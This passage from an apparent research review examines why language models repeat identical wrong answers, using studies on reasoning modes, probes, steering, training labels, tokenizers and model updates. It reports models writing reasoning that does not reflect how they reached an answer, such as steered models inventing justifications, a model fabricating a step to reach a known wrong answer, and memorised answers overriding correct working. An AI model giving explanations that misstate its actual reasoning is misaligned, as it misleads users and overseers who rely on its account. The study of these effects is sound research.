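where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose that six runs are wrong, four giving answer A and two giving answer B. Then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30, or about 0.47. The index is 1 if all six give the same answer and 0 if all six differ.

The index is calculated only from wrong answers. A model that solves an item on six of eight runs and makes the same mistake on the other two has an index of 1, although a majority vote would get that item right. The index should therefore be reported with accuracy. It also can't be calculated from fewer than two wrong runs, which rules out items that a model almost always solves.

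### Reasoning on and off

Reasoning might keep a model from repeating the same wrong answer, because it lets the model try other approaches. This is hard to test because reasoning models usually also differ from other models in training data and size. Bahuguna tried to test three reasoning models through paid online services, but one wasn't available, and another, Qwen3.5-9B, used all 4,096 of its allowed tokens every time without reaching an answer.

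Althoubi avoided these problems by using Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. A setting in the prompt turns their written reasoning on or off without changing the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both ways on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, eight times per problem. With four other models included, there were 74,944 runs, half of them from Qwen3. The table gives the average collision index for the Qwen3 models.

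| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

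The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference, this would be as unlikely as ten heads in a row, about one in a thousand. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparisons involve only two models, from the same family, and the same five sets of problems. Four of the ten differences could be due to chance if taken alone, so the case rests on all ten being increases.

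#### The control for accuracy

Reasoning also made the models much more accurate, so the two columns for each model average over different problems. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen3-8B got at least two runs wrong on 117 problems with reasoning off and only 25 with it on. Those 25 are probably harder, and models may simply repeat the same mistake more often on hard problems.

To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index rose in all nine usable comparisons, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before. The tenth, AMC at 32B, had only seven such problems, too few to use. The change in the mix of problems therefore explains little of the effect.

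Faulty answer keys could still explain some of this repetition. If the key is wrong, a model that reasons well will repeatedly give the correct answer and be marked wrong, while the same model without reasoning may give varied answers. The matched comparison doesn't remove such items. Someone would have to check the repeated "errors" by hand, as Vendrow and colleagues did with older benchmarks.

#### Fewer problems at risk

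Voting should help less when more of a model's wrong runs give the same answer, but this affects the result only on some problems. Suppose three of eight runs are right. The right answer loses the vote if the five wrong runs all agree, but wins if they split two, two and one. Once five of the eight runs are right, the right answer wins regardless of how the errors are distributed.

Althoubi therefore counted the problems on which fewer than half the runs were right. On average across the ten comparisons, these made up 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The reduction was largest in competition mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 80% to 17% on AIME but only from 47% to 34% on GPQA Diamond, where voting remained risky on about a third of the questions even with reasoning.

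Reasoning models therefore get most runs wrong less often, but when they do, the wrong runs are more likely to give the same answer. This should make voting less accurate on those problems, but it is uncertain whether the effect is measurable. When one to three of eight runs were right, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others. There were too few such problems to rule out chance.

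Giving more weight to confident runs didn't help. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

#### What Althoubi withdrew

On MATH-500, voting over eight runs instead of using one cut errors by 25% for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. An earlier version of the paper reported that voting helped non-reasoning models three times as much, since their accuracy rose by 3.5 points and that of reasoning models by 1.1. Althoubi withdrew the claim because the reasoning models already got about 96% right with a single run and so had much less to gain.

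Althoubi also dropped a measure based on how many problems a model got wrong on every run, because it too depended on how much room the model had to improve. The study therefore doesn't establish whether reasoning leaves a model with more or fewer self-consistent errors in total. It shows that errors concentrate on the problems a model still gets wrong.

#### Closed frontier models

It isn't clear whether the strongest closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, behave the same way. The comparison works because anyone can download Qwen3 and confirm that only the reasoning has changed. Outsiders can't confirm this for a model they reach through a company's servers, even if it has a similar setting. Althoubi recounts that when Bahuguna tried to switch the reasoning mode of one hosted model, the provider accepted the setting but ignored it.

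Current frontier models are also much stronger than Qwen3 and would miss far fewer of these problems, so measuring their collisions would require harder tests. The experiment compares reasoning with no reasoning, while users of the strongest models mostly choose between levels of effort. Moving from medium to high effort might concentrate errors further, or it might let the model reason long enough to find its mistake.

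## Why different reasoning ends in the same wrong answer

Reasoning makes a model's final answers less varied, even though it gives the model many chances to take a different route. When Althoubi turned reasoning on in the Qwen3 models, the number of distinct answers to open-ended problems fell to between 43% and 65% of what it had been. Part of that drop is due to the models being right more often, but the collision index, which counts only wrong answers, also rose. Ten failed runs may differ in wording, order of steps and even method, and still end in the same wrong number.

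There are four main explanations, and each one predicts something that an experimenter could check.

| Explanation | What happens in the failed runs | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared faulty step | The wording differs but every run makes the same mistake | Correcting that one step puts every run right |
| Different errors, one answer | The runs make unrelated mistakes that lead to the same result | A correction that puts one run right leaves others wrong |
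| An attractive wrong answer | Something in the question pulls every route towards one answer | Removing or changing the cue changes the answer |
| An early answer | The model has an answer before it reasons, and the reasoning supports it | The model gives the same wrong answer if it has to answer at once |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same item. A misleading number in the question may lead every run to make the same faulty step, and an early answer may keep every run from going back to fix it. A model may also have learned the wrong answer from faulty labels in its training data, which would look much like an early answer.

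### The same mistake in different words

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether runs that share a wrong answer also share a mistake. They used problems from six mathematics competitions, with 32 runs per problem, and grouped the failed runs by final answer. They then gave another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, pairs of failed runs, some with the same wrong answer and some with different ones. It judged whether both runs in a pair failed because of the same underlying logical error, ignoring differences in phrasing and notation.

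On 94% of the 127 problems, pairs of runs with the same wrong answer were more likely to share an error than pairs with different wrong answers. Runs with the same wrong answer also had more three-word sequences in common, a cruder measure that needs no judge.

The 94% is a share of problems, not of pairs. A problem counts towards it whether the two rates are 90% and 10% or 30% and 25%, so we learn that a shared answer is a sign of a shared error, but not how reliable a sign. The procedure also didn't hide the final answers from the judge, and matching answers may have inclined it to see matching errors. More seriously, the comparison required each problem to have at least two different wrong answers, so the test left out the problems that most need explaining, those on which all the failed runs agreed.

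The faulty step can be a very small part of a run. Liu and colleagues compared runs on the 2025 AIME competition using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Of the 403 pairs of runs they examined with different final answers, 76% had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. On one problem, three runs had pairwise similarities of at least 0.997, although one gave the correct answer, 504, and the other two gave 48 and 424. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from overall similarity about whether two runs made the same mistake, and has to find the first step that goes wrong in each.

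#### Uniform errors are harder to train away

Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in *reinforcement learning*. In the version they used, a model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. They trained Qwen3-8B this way on a separate set of problems and compared its competition results before and after.

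For each competition problem, the number of distinct wrong answers divided by the number of wrong runs measures how varied the errors are. A low ratio means uniform errors. After training, results improved on about 80% of the problems in the quarter with the most varied errors, and this share was lower for problems with more uniform errors.

This ratio overstates variety on problems that the model nearly always solves, since a single wrong run out of 32 counts as perfectly varied. But the same trend appeared among problems that the model had failed on all 32 runs, where the number of wrong runs is always the same. This is probably because a model that makes varied errors is trying several approaches, one of which may eventually work and earn a reward. If every run makes the same mistake, training has no successful run to reinforce.

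The researchers then changed the training so that it penalised a problem's common wrong answers more than its rare ones. In four of the competition sets, the original model had failed 64 problems on every run. It solved 22 of them at least once after standard training and 30 after the modified training. More training can therefore fix at least some failures that look permanent from 32 runs.

### Different mistakes with the same result

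One of the problems in that paper, number 21 from AIME 2026, has wrong answers of both kinds. The task is to find the sum of all radii r for which a circle centred at (4, 39) is tangent to the parabola 2y = x² − 8x + 12.

Write u for (x − 4)². The parabola is then y = u/2 − 2, and the squared distance from the centre of the circle to a point on the parabola is

f = u + (u/2 − 41)² = u²/4 − 40u + 1681.

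A circle touches the parabola where this distance momentarily stops changing as x changes. That happens at u = 80, where f = 81, and at x = 4, where u = 0 and f = 1681. The radii are the square roots of f, 9 and 41, which add up to 50.

The radius of 41 is easy to miss because its circle doesn't look like a typical tangent circle. It touches the parabola at the parabola's lowest point but also crosses it higher up on both sides. The circle of radius 9 sits inside the parabola and touches it at two points without crossing.

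All 32 runs of Qwen3-8B found both values of f. They differed in what they did next:

- Nine runs answered 9. They took the smallest distance to be the only point of tangency.
- Four runs answered 41, because they mistook 1681 for the minimum.
- Six runs answered 0. They kept only one of the radii but also accepted its negative, so that the two cancelled out.

Runs that allow negative radii answer 0 whichever radii they find, because each radius cancels with its negative. A run that keeps only the radius 9 solves r² = 81 to get r = 9 or r = −9, and the sum is 0. A run that keeps only 41 gets 41 − 41 = 0. A run that kept both would also get 0, since 9 + 41 − 9 − 41 = 0.

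These six runs share one mistake, the negative radius. But if a teacher corrected only that, some of the runs would change their answer to 9 and others to 41, and all of them would still be wrong. Liu and colleagues present the problem as an example of runs with the same wrong answer following nearly identical reasoning. That description fits the runs that answered 9 or 41 better than the runs that answered 0. They acknowledge as a limitation that grouping runs by final answer can't separate different errors that produce the same answer.

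Teachers have long faced this problem, because students can reach the same wrong answer through different misconceptions. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates several misconceptions that could explain a student's wrong answer to a school maths problem. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package held 10 spoons, but the student answered 4. A student could misunderstand the story, treat the three used spoons as extra ones, and solve x + 5 + 3 = 12. Another could write the correct equation, x + 5 − 3 = 12, but make an algebra mistake by subtracting the 3 instead of adding it. Because these errors are simulated, they show that one wrong answer can have several sources, but not how often this happens in a model's own runs.

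How often different reasoning ends in the same wrong answer must depend partly on the form of the question. When the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, two unrelated errors will rarely give the same result unless something like the cancelling radii leads both to it. With four options, unrelated errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. With two options, such as whether to walk or drive, all wrong runs give the same answer whatever their reasoning. Identical wrong answers are therefore good evidence of a shared mistake on an open-ended problem, weaker evidence on a multiple-choice question, and no evidence on a two-way choice.

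### A cue that favours one answer

The 50-metre distance in the car wash question can lead to the same wrong answer through different reasoning. A run may favour walking on the grounds that it is faster, more convenient or more efficient, but in each case the reasoning compares a short walk with a short drive and leaves out that the car needs to be at the car wash.

Wu and colleagues call this *salience bias*. A prominent but irrelevant detail leads the model into a calculation, and the model overlooks a basic requirement. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 questions that ask for help with an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each question includes numbers that prompt a calculation. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap on 54.8% of the questions, and eight scored below 30%. These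 rates are a poor guide to everyday use because whenever a strong model spotted the trap in a question, the researchers had the question rewritten to hide it better.

The more useful experiment asked whether the models lacked the relevant fact or had it and didn't use it. Wu and colleagues took the answers in which a model had mentioned the problem and then gone along with the plan anyway. They put these cases to four of the models again in three ways:

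- They asked about the underlying fact by itself, without the plan or the numbers. All four models now responded correctly in more than 90% of cases.
- They told the model what the trap was, with similar results.
- They only hinted that the plan might not be feasible. This got above 90% for GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2 but not for Claude Opus 4.6 or DeepSeek-R1.

It isn't surprising that a model could state a fact it had already mentioned. The researchers didn't ask again about the harder cases, in which the model never mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in this way on 41.1% of the questions, about three times as often as it mentioned the problem and went along anyway. The experiment shows that models can fail to act on a fact they can state, but it doesn't show that this explains most of the failures.

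Changing the cue or the instructions is a better test. Models fell for the trap more often when a question contained more irrelevant numbers, although questions with more numbers may also be harder in other ways. Wu and colleagues told two models to check first whether the task was feasible, and both avoided more traps. Requiring an explicit verdict on feasibility before continuing helped less. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models wrote the verdict as a formality and then didn't use it.

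#### Six identical answers to a spatial puzzle

A cue can also lead different models to the same answer. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested models on computer-generated pictures, asking progressively harder questions that ended with one about a change to the scene. They published ten models' results on five individual questions. On a path-finding puzzle, only GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly. Six of the other nine answered "stay the same", the answer one would get by ignoring the change described in the question. The researchers warn against counting these as six independent errors.

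The models may agree simply because "stay the same" is a default that often works. Always giving the most common correct answer for that type of puzzle, without looking at the pictures, would get 41.4% of these final questions right. The models also ran with low reasoning effort or none, except for one that has no such setting, so they had little opportunity to work out the effect of the change.

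The same set of verdicts includes an item about symmetry that only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved, although it ranked seventh of the ten models overall. The two leading models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, missed both this item and the path-finding one. Each is a hard item that one model unexpectedly solved, so neither meets the conditions for an isolated failure.

*ADAGE* (2026), a study of analogies in Arabic, Japanese and Amharic, reports a similar convergence across many items. On average, the most popular wrong option received 53–65% of an item's wrong answers, depending on the language. The study compares this with the 33% that each of three wrong options would get if the answers were spread evenly. That baseline is too low, because one option usually comes out ahead by chance. If three models each pick one of three wrong options at random, the most popular option gets 63% of their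 answers on average, and with five models it still gets 56%. Much of the reported convergence could therefore be chance.

Every model receives the same question, so a cue in the question, by itself, explains a failure that many models share. It can explain one model's isolated failure only if that model reacts to the cue much more strongly than comparable models do.

### An answer before the reasoning

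On some questions, a model's final answer is predictable before it has written any reasoning. If that answer is wrong, separate runs can reason differently and still reach it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a reasoning model's final answer from an unfinished run. They trained probes on the model's hidden states, cut the reasoning short to force an immediate answer, and had another model read the text so far and identify which answer it pointed to. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in most detail.

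On MMLU, whose fairly easy multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, the probes and the forced answers predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start. The model reading the text couldn't identify that answer until much later. The models were therefore writing what looked like deliberation when their answer was already fairly predictable. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on, so the reasoning seems to have helped determine the answer.

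Passages in which a model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation were also linked to real changes in its answer. They appeared almost only in runs where the probes detected a large shift from one answer to another.

#### Changing the answer from inside

A prediction doesn't prove that an early answer causes the final one. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether it does by altering the hidden states of five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

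They averaged the hidden states at the last token before the reasoning, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that separates the two answers. On new questions, this direction predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task. It did worst on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, the task where reasoning improved accuracy the most.

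The researchers then added a multiple of this direction to the hidden states while the model was writing, a technique known as *steering*. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than a random change of the same size. The written reasoning changed to fit the new answer. In one run, a model that had correctly described the footballer Lionel Messi now wrote that he was a basketball player and based its conclusion on that. In other runs, the stated facts were still true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

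These models are small and old, and when Cox and colleagues repeated the steering on a reasoning model, it rarely changed the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied a different choice, whether to use a software tool the user had provided. A probe predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning. Steering reversed 7% to 79% of choices, depending on the model and the benchmark, while steering along an unrelated direction reversed none.

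One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B correctly answered that it couldn't play music. With steering, it again noted that the request was for music, not a volume change, but treated the volume control as the way to play the song and set the volume to 100.

#### Reasons for doubt

Some decisions form late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that has to decide whether to act or abstain. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision no better than the text alone did, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. Its AUROC rose to 0.976 at the very end, but the paper cautions that a probe at that point may only be picking up what the model has just written.

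Probes used in the middle of the reasoning have a related problem. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out that just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, its hidden state has to contain that name, whether or not it is the final choice. In correct runs on a synthetic puzzle, the paper examines the token before the first mention of a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe at that token identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22% of the time, which is close to chance. A probe that seems to detect a settled answer may therefore only be detecting the name the model is about to write.

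Han and colleagues found the opposite with a different model, task and type of probe. Their probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate. The objection is also weaker against probes that Cox's and Esakkiraja's teams applied before the reasoning began, because no answer was about to appear at that point.

Althoubi's comparison is another reason not to treat early answers as a general explanation. The Qwen3 models' wrong answers became more scattered when reasoning was turned off. If the models had usually settled on a wrong answer before reasoning, the same answer should have stayed dominant. At least part of their agreement must therefore arise during reasoning.

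#### Early signs of failure

Most of the probe experiments cover right and wrong answers together. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) studied what distinguishes failed runs. They needed only the probabilities a model assigned to each token, which some companies release for closed models.

For each run, they measured the model's uncertainty over the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and over the whole run. They then trained a simple classifier to predict wrong final answers from these measurements. If an early stretch predicted failure better than the whole run did, they called the pattern *committed failure*, on the theory that the model had already settled on a wrong approach and the later uncertainty was just noise. If the whole run predicted failure best, they called the pattern *persistent uncertainty*.

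Fourteen of the 23 combinations of model and benchmark showed committed failure, and nine showed persistent uncertainty. The early stretch's advantage was tiny, averaging 0.013 on a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1, and in most of the 14 cases, the individual result could have been due to chance. Thoria and colleagues count the early stretch's better performance in all 14 as support for the theory, but they defined committed failure as the cases where the early stretch did better.

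Even a large advantage would be ambiguous. A model may start out uncertain because the question is hard, and hard questions produce more failures whether or not the model commits to anything. The labels also describe a model's failures across a whole benchmark, so they don't show what happened on any one item. The main analysis used one run per question, so it couldn't check whether committed failures end in the same wrong answer each time.

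A smaller test with 15 runs per question suggests that many failures don't produce the same wrong answer every time. It covered three models, including Gemma4-31B, which the study had classed as committed on those questions. For all three, disagreement between runs (score about 0.78) predicted failure far better than uncertainty within a single run (about 0.42). If most failures had repeated the same wrong answer, disagreement would have predicted them poorly.

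The evidence for early answers is therefore strongest on questions that a model can answer without much reasoning, and weak for failures on difficult ones. An isolated failure could belong to either group. A trick question that a model misreads may behave like an easy recall question for which it has stored the wrong answer, while on a competition problem the model is more likely to make a mistake at some step in its reasoning.

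### What the written reasoning can't show

Finding a mistake in the failed runs on a particular item may not show why the model got it wrong. In the steering experiments, Cox and colleagues knew why the answer had changed, because they had changed it themselves, but the model's written reasoning contained a different explanation. Someone reading the Messi run would conclude that the model had its facts about footballers wrong. Steering is an artificial intervention, so these experiments show that a fluent explanation can be invented, but not how often that happens in ordinary runs.

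Ikram and colleagues found the same thing without using hidden states. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4 the spoon problem along with the student's answer of 4, it solved the equation correctly, got 10, and then subtracted 6 without justification to get 4. The model already had the answer 4 and added the subtraction to reach it, so that error didn't cause the wrong answer.

This limits what Liu and colleagues' comparison of failed runs can show. Their judge read the text, so it could detect whether two runs contained the same faulty step, but not whether that step led to the answer or was written to justify an answer the model already had. In the AIME runs, the faulty steps probably led to the wrong answers, because Qwen3-8B is very unlikely to have had an answer to that problem before working on it. When a short question has an obvious-looking answer, the text is much weaker evidence of how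 the model reached its answer.

Changing a suspected cause of the error and running the item again gives better evidence than reading the model's reasoning. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can correct the suspected step and let the model continue, or cut the reasoning off at different points and see which answer it gives. Outsiders can't edit the hidden reasoning of a closed model, but they can remove the suspected cue from the question, replace a multiple-choice question with an open one, or compare answers at different effort settings. If the model still gives the wrong answer after all of these changes, reading more of its reasoning is unlikely to reveal the cause.

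## How training gives one model a failure that others lack

When only one model gets a question wrong, at least part of the cause must be how its developers made it. They first build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. They then train the model to predict huge amounts of text (*pre-training*), and finally to follow instructions and reason towards correct answers (*post-training*). Any of these steps can introduce an error, and so can replacing the model with a new version.

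Researchers have rarely traced a particular wrong answer to its origin. They know much more about how often similarly trained models differ on individual questions, which is evidence that such failures occur but doesn't explain why.

### Wrong answers rewarded in training

Reinforcement learning rewards answers that match an answer key, so a faulty key makes the wrong answer more likely. A model trained on other problems, or with a correct key, won't learn the same error.

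Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes what appears to be such a case. During training, the model was calculating the area S of a triangle and reached −½S = −12, which gives S = 24. It repeatedly found 24 and then wrote 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", switched to capital letters and blamed a demon for the error. Its final response correctly multiplied both sides by −2 to get 24, but then gave the area as 48. Anthropic calls this *answer thrashing* and had also seen it in Claude Opus 4.5.

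According to the card, a wrong label had earned the model a higher reward for answering 48, and thrashing often occurred on problems with wrong labels. Anthropic also looked for the cause inside the model, with two tools:

- An *attribution graph* traces which internal features contributed to an output. It led from the written "48" back to a feature for saying 48, which was already active during the problem statement.
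- An *activation oracle* puts a model's hidden states into words. Applied to one token of the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

Both results suggest that the model had memorised 48 as the answer to this problem and retrieved it before doing any work. The evidence is unusually direct because Anthropic had the label, the transcript and access to the model's internals. But it concerns only one problem, and the card doesn't report the decisive experiment of repeating the training with the right label. Anthropic also found that features related to panic and frustration were active during thrashing. The panic feature was active in many other long stretches of reasoning too, so it doesn't help identify the cause.

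An experiment with deliberately wrong labels supports the idea that a model can have both a correct method and a memorised wrong answer. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that, early in training, a model mostly gave the correct, reasoned answer on the mislabelled items and only later memorised the wrong labels.

Anthropic revised its explanation in the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Thrashing can also happen without wrong labels, for example when the model keeps writing a different variable name in code from the intended one, so Anthropic now attributes the behaviour more broadly to memorised sequences. It estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, and about 70% less often in Mythos Preview's training than in Opus 4.6's. The model usually recovers, but sometimes it stops and returns an empty answer.

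All of this happened in training. Anthropic didn't see answer thrashing in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to be common outside training for either model, so it isn't a documented case of a released model failing where others succeed. The low rate of thrashing doesn't rule out less visible failures, because thrashing appears only when the model's reasoning contradicts the memorised answer. If a problem is too hard for the model to work out, or the model answers without reasoning through it, a wrong label in training could lead it to give a wrong answer confidently, with no sign of conflict.

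Something similar happens when models take tests. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites benchmark problems to ask for a different quantity, and reports that models sometimes still give the original answer. In one case, the original answer was 20 and the new answer was −1. The model calculated 100 − 101 = −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| is 20, although it is 99. These errors were more common on older benchmarks, which models are more likely to have seen in training, so the pattern is consistent with memorisation. But many developers' models have seen the same public benchmarks, so this kind of memorisation should mostly produce shared errors.

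#### Rewards without an answer key

Training can reward wrong answers even when it uses no answer key. *Test-time reinforcement learning* rewards whichever answer wins a majority vote over the model's own runs. If the most common answer to a problem is wrong, the training makes it more common.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems through this kind of training, using three models and four benchmarks. In most model-benchmark combinations, the model got worse on far more problems than it learned to solve. One model permanently lost accuracy on 54% of the problems in MATH-500, while its overall score held steady or rose slightly. Qwen3-4B mostly avoided such losses because it reliably solved 74.4% of its problems from the start.

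A model trained this way stops solving problems for which its most common answer was already wrong, and these problems could differ between two models. It isn't known how much companies rely on such rewards for their released models. Later training with a correct answer key may not undo the damage, since it helps least on problems where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

### Tokens the model hardly saw

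A tokenizer can make a model fail on a single word. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, using a smaller dataset. A string of characters that is common in that dataset gets its own token, but if the string is rare in the model's training text, the model has little chance to learn what the token means.

Suppose a username appears thousands of times on a forum, and the developers use the forum to build the tokenizer but leave it out of the training text. The username becomes a single token. The model represents each token by a list of numbers, which training adjusts mainly when the token appears. For this username, the numbers stay close to their random starting values, so the model receives something like noise instead of a meaningful representation. A model with a different tokenizer might split the username into three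 familiar pieces and process it correctly.

*Fishing for Magikarp* calls these *under-trained tokens*. Others call them *glitch tokens*, because they can lead to invented or garbled output. The study found them in a range of open-weight models, all now old. The problem persists, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits the affected text into different tokens without changing the model's weights.

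If a model fails on a question that contains an unusual name or string, users can test for a glitch token by replacing the string or putting spaces between its letters. A glitch token should cause trouble in every question that contains it, even a request to repeat the word. The mechanism is well established and specific to a tokenizer and its training data, so it can easily cause failures that other models lack. But none of the failures described so far looks like this. The car wash question, for example, contains only common words, and models that fail it give fluent, relevant answers.

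### Chance in training

Training involves many random choices, including the starting values of the weights and the order of the training examples. A number called a *seed* determines these choices. Researchers can train the same model on the same data with several seeds and compare the results item by item. Any real difference between the trained models then comes from the random choices.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared versions of BERT, a small early language model used for classifying text, trained with different random seeds. On all but one of the tasks, these models gave the same answer on over 90% of the ordinary test examples. Changing the seed for pre-training as well as for the later fine-tuning lowered agreement by only one or two percentage points on these examples, but by much more on "challenge sets", whose examples differ from those in training. Chance therefore mattered most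 on unusual questions, which many reported isolated failures involve.

*PolyPythias* (2025), a similar study of text-generating models, compared fifty pre-training runs. Performance at predicting text was largely stable across seeds. Models with similar average performance can still answer individual questions differently, so the study separately measured agreement on individual multiple-choice answers.

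Some of the apparent difference between models trained with different seeds comes from testing, not training. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same reinforcement learning with five seeds, on 1,023 mathematics problems. They listed the problems each trained model solved in at most 10% of attempts, then compared lists by dividing the number of problems on both by the number on at least one, so identical lists would score 1. With 32 attempts per problem, lists from different seeds scored 0.751. Two lists from testing the same model twice scored 0.798. Retesting one model therefore reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between seeds (0.202 out of 0.249).

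The remaining difference could plausibly grow through early luck. A model that rarely solves a problem may happen to solve it early in one training run and get a reward to build on, but never solve it in another. Chakma and colleagues counted 218 hard problems that earned no reward in at least one of the training runs. In a later test of 128 runs per problem, the model could solve 116 of them at least occasionally. The researchers didn't test whether early luck made a lasting difference.

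Chance can make two models differ on individual items, but the evidence comes from small models. Training a frontier model several times to compare seeds would be extremely expensive, and the five seeds in this experiment all started from the same pre-trained model. We therefore don't know whether a current model would have avoided a particular failure with a different seed.

### Items lost in an update

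A new version of a model can fail items that the old one solved, even if its average score is higher. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls such a loss a *negative flip*. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 answered the howler monkey.

The study covered five updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered each item once, at temperature 0 and with reasoning turned off. For the items that the old version answered correctly, the table gives the share that the new version got wrong.

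| Update | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 4.2% | 6.1% | 27.4% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 2.6% | 5.2% | 29.3% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 8.1% | 20.0% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 23.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 4.9% | 17.7% | 24.7% | 47.2% |

Average accuracy rose in every case except Llama on MMLU-Pro, where it fell by 0.6 points. A change of tokenizer can't explain the losses in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma updates, because each update kept the previous version's tokenizer.

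How hard an item was for the old version only partly explained whether it was lost. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence in the old answer predicted a loss fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. The AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.70 on MATH, and it was close to chance for most updates on one of the two programming benchmarks.

#### Lucky guesses

Many of the losses on multiple-choice questions aren't real. A model that guessed right before an update may guess wrong after it without having lost any knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate the share of all questions that flip this way as

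(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b),

where a is the accuracy before, b is the accuracy after and k is the number of options. The first factor is the expected share of lucky guesses, since a guess among k options is wrong k − 1 times for each time it is right.

For the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the formula accounts for all the losses on GPQA. The new version lost 13.6% of all the questions, and the formula predicts 14.0% from guessing alone. On MMLU-Pro, the new version lost 12.2%. The formula predicts 3.7% if every question is treated as having ten options, so guessing doesn't explain the loss of the other 8.5% of the questions. The correction is rough because it assumes that a model spreads its guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know the answer, and models that keep repeating one wrong answer don't do that.

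Harmon and colleagues used this correction in almost 30 comparisons of models before and after further training, on 12 benchmarks. They found mostly low to moderate losses, with the largest on questions about culture and factual knowledge, while mathematics and logic often improved a lot. Larger models generally lost less. They also warn that a model may still know an answer that is counted as lost. For example, a model given extra training on code might answer a question about the US president and then continue with lines of code, making the answer hard for a grader to find.

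#### Losses that persist across runs

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times on the old and new versions of two small models to separate lasting losses from chance errors. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but 12.7% of the questions became reliably harder for the model, while 15.3% became reliably easier.

The size of the changes is the best evidence that they are real. Among the Qwen questions that changed, the median change was nine runs out of ten, so at least half went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong or the other way round. Sampling can't plausibly explain that. Cacioli also tested the counts by randomly swapping the version labels, and Qwen's 254 losses fell within the resulting range. But the upper end of that range, 299, is about where it would be if a coin toss decided whether each of the 560 changed questions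 was a loss or a gain. The test therefore seems to check whether losses outnumber gains, not whether the changes happened.

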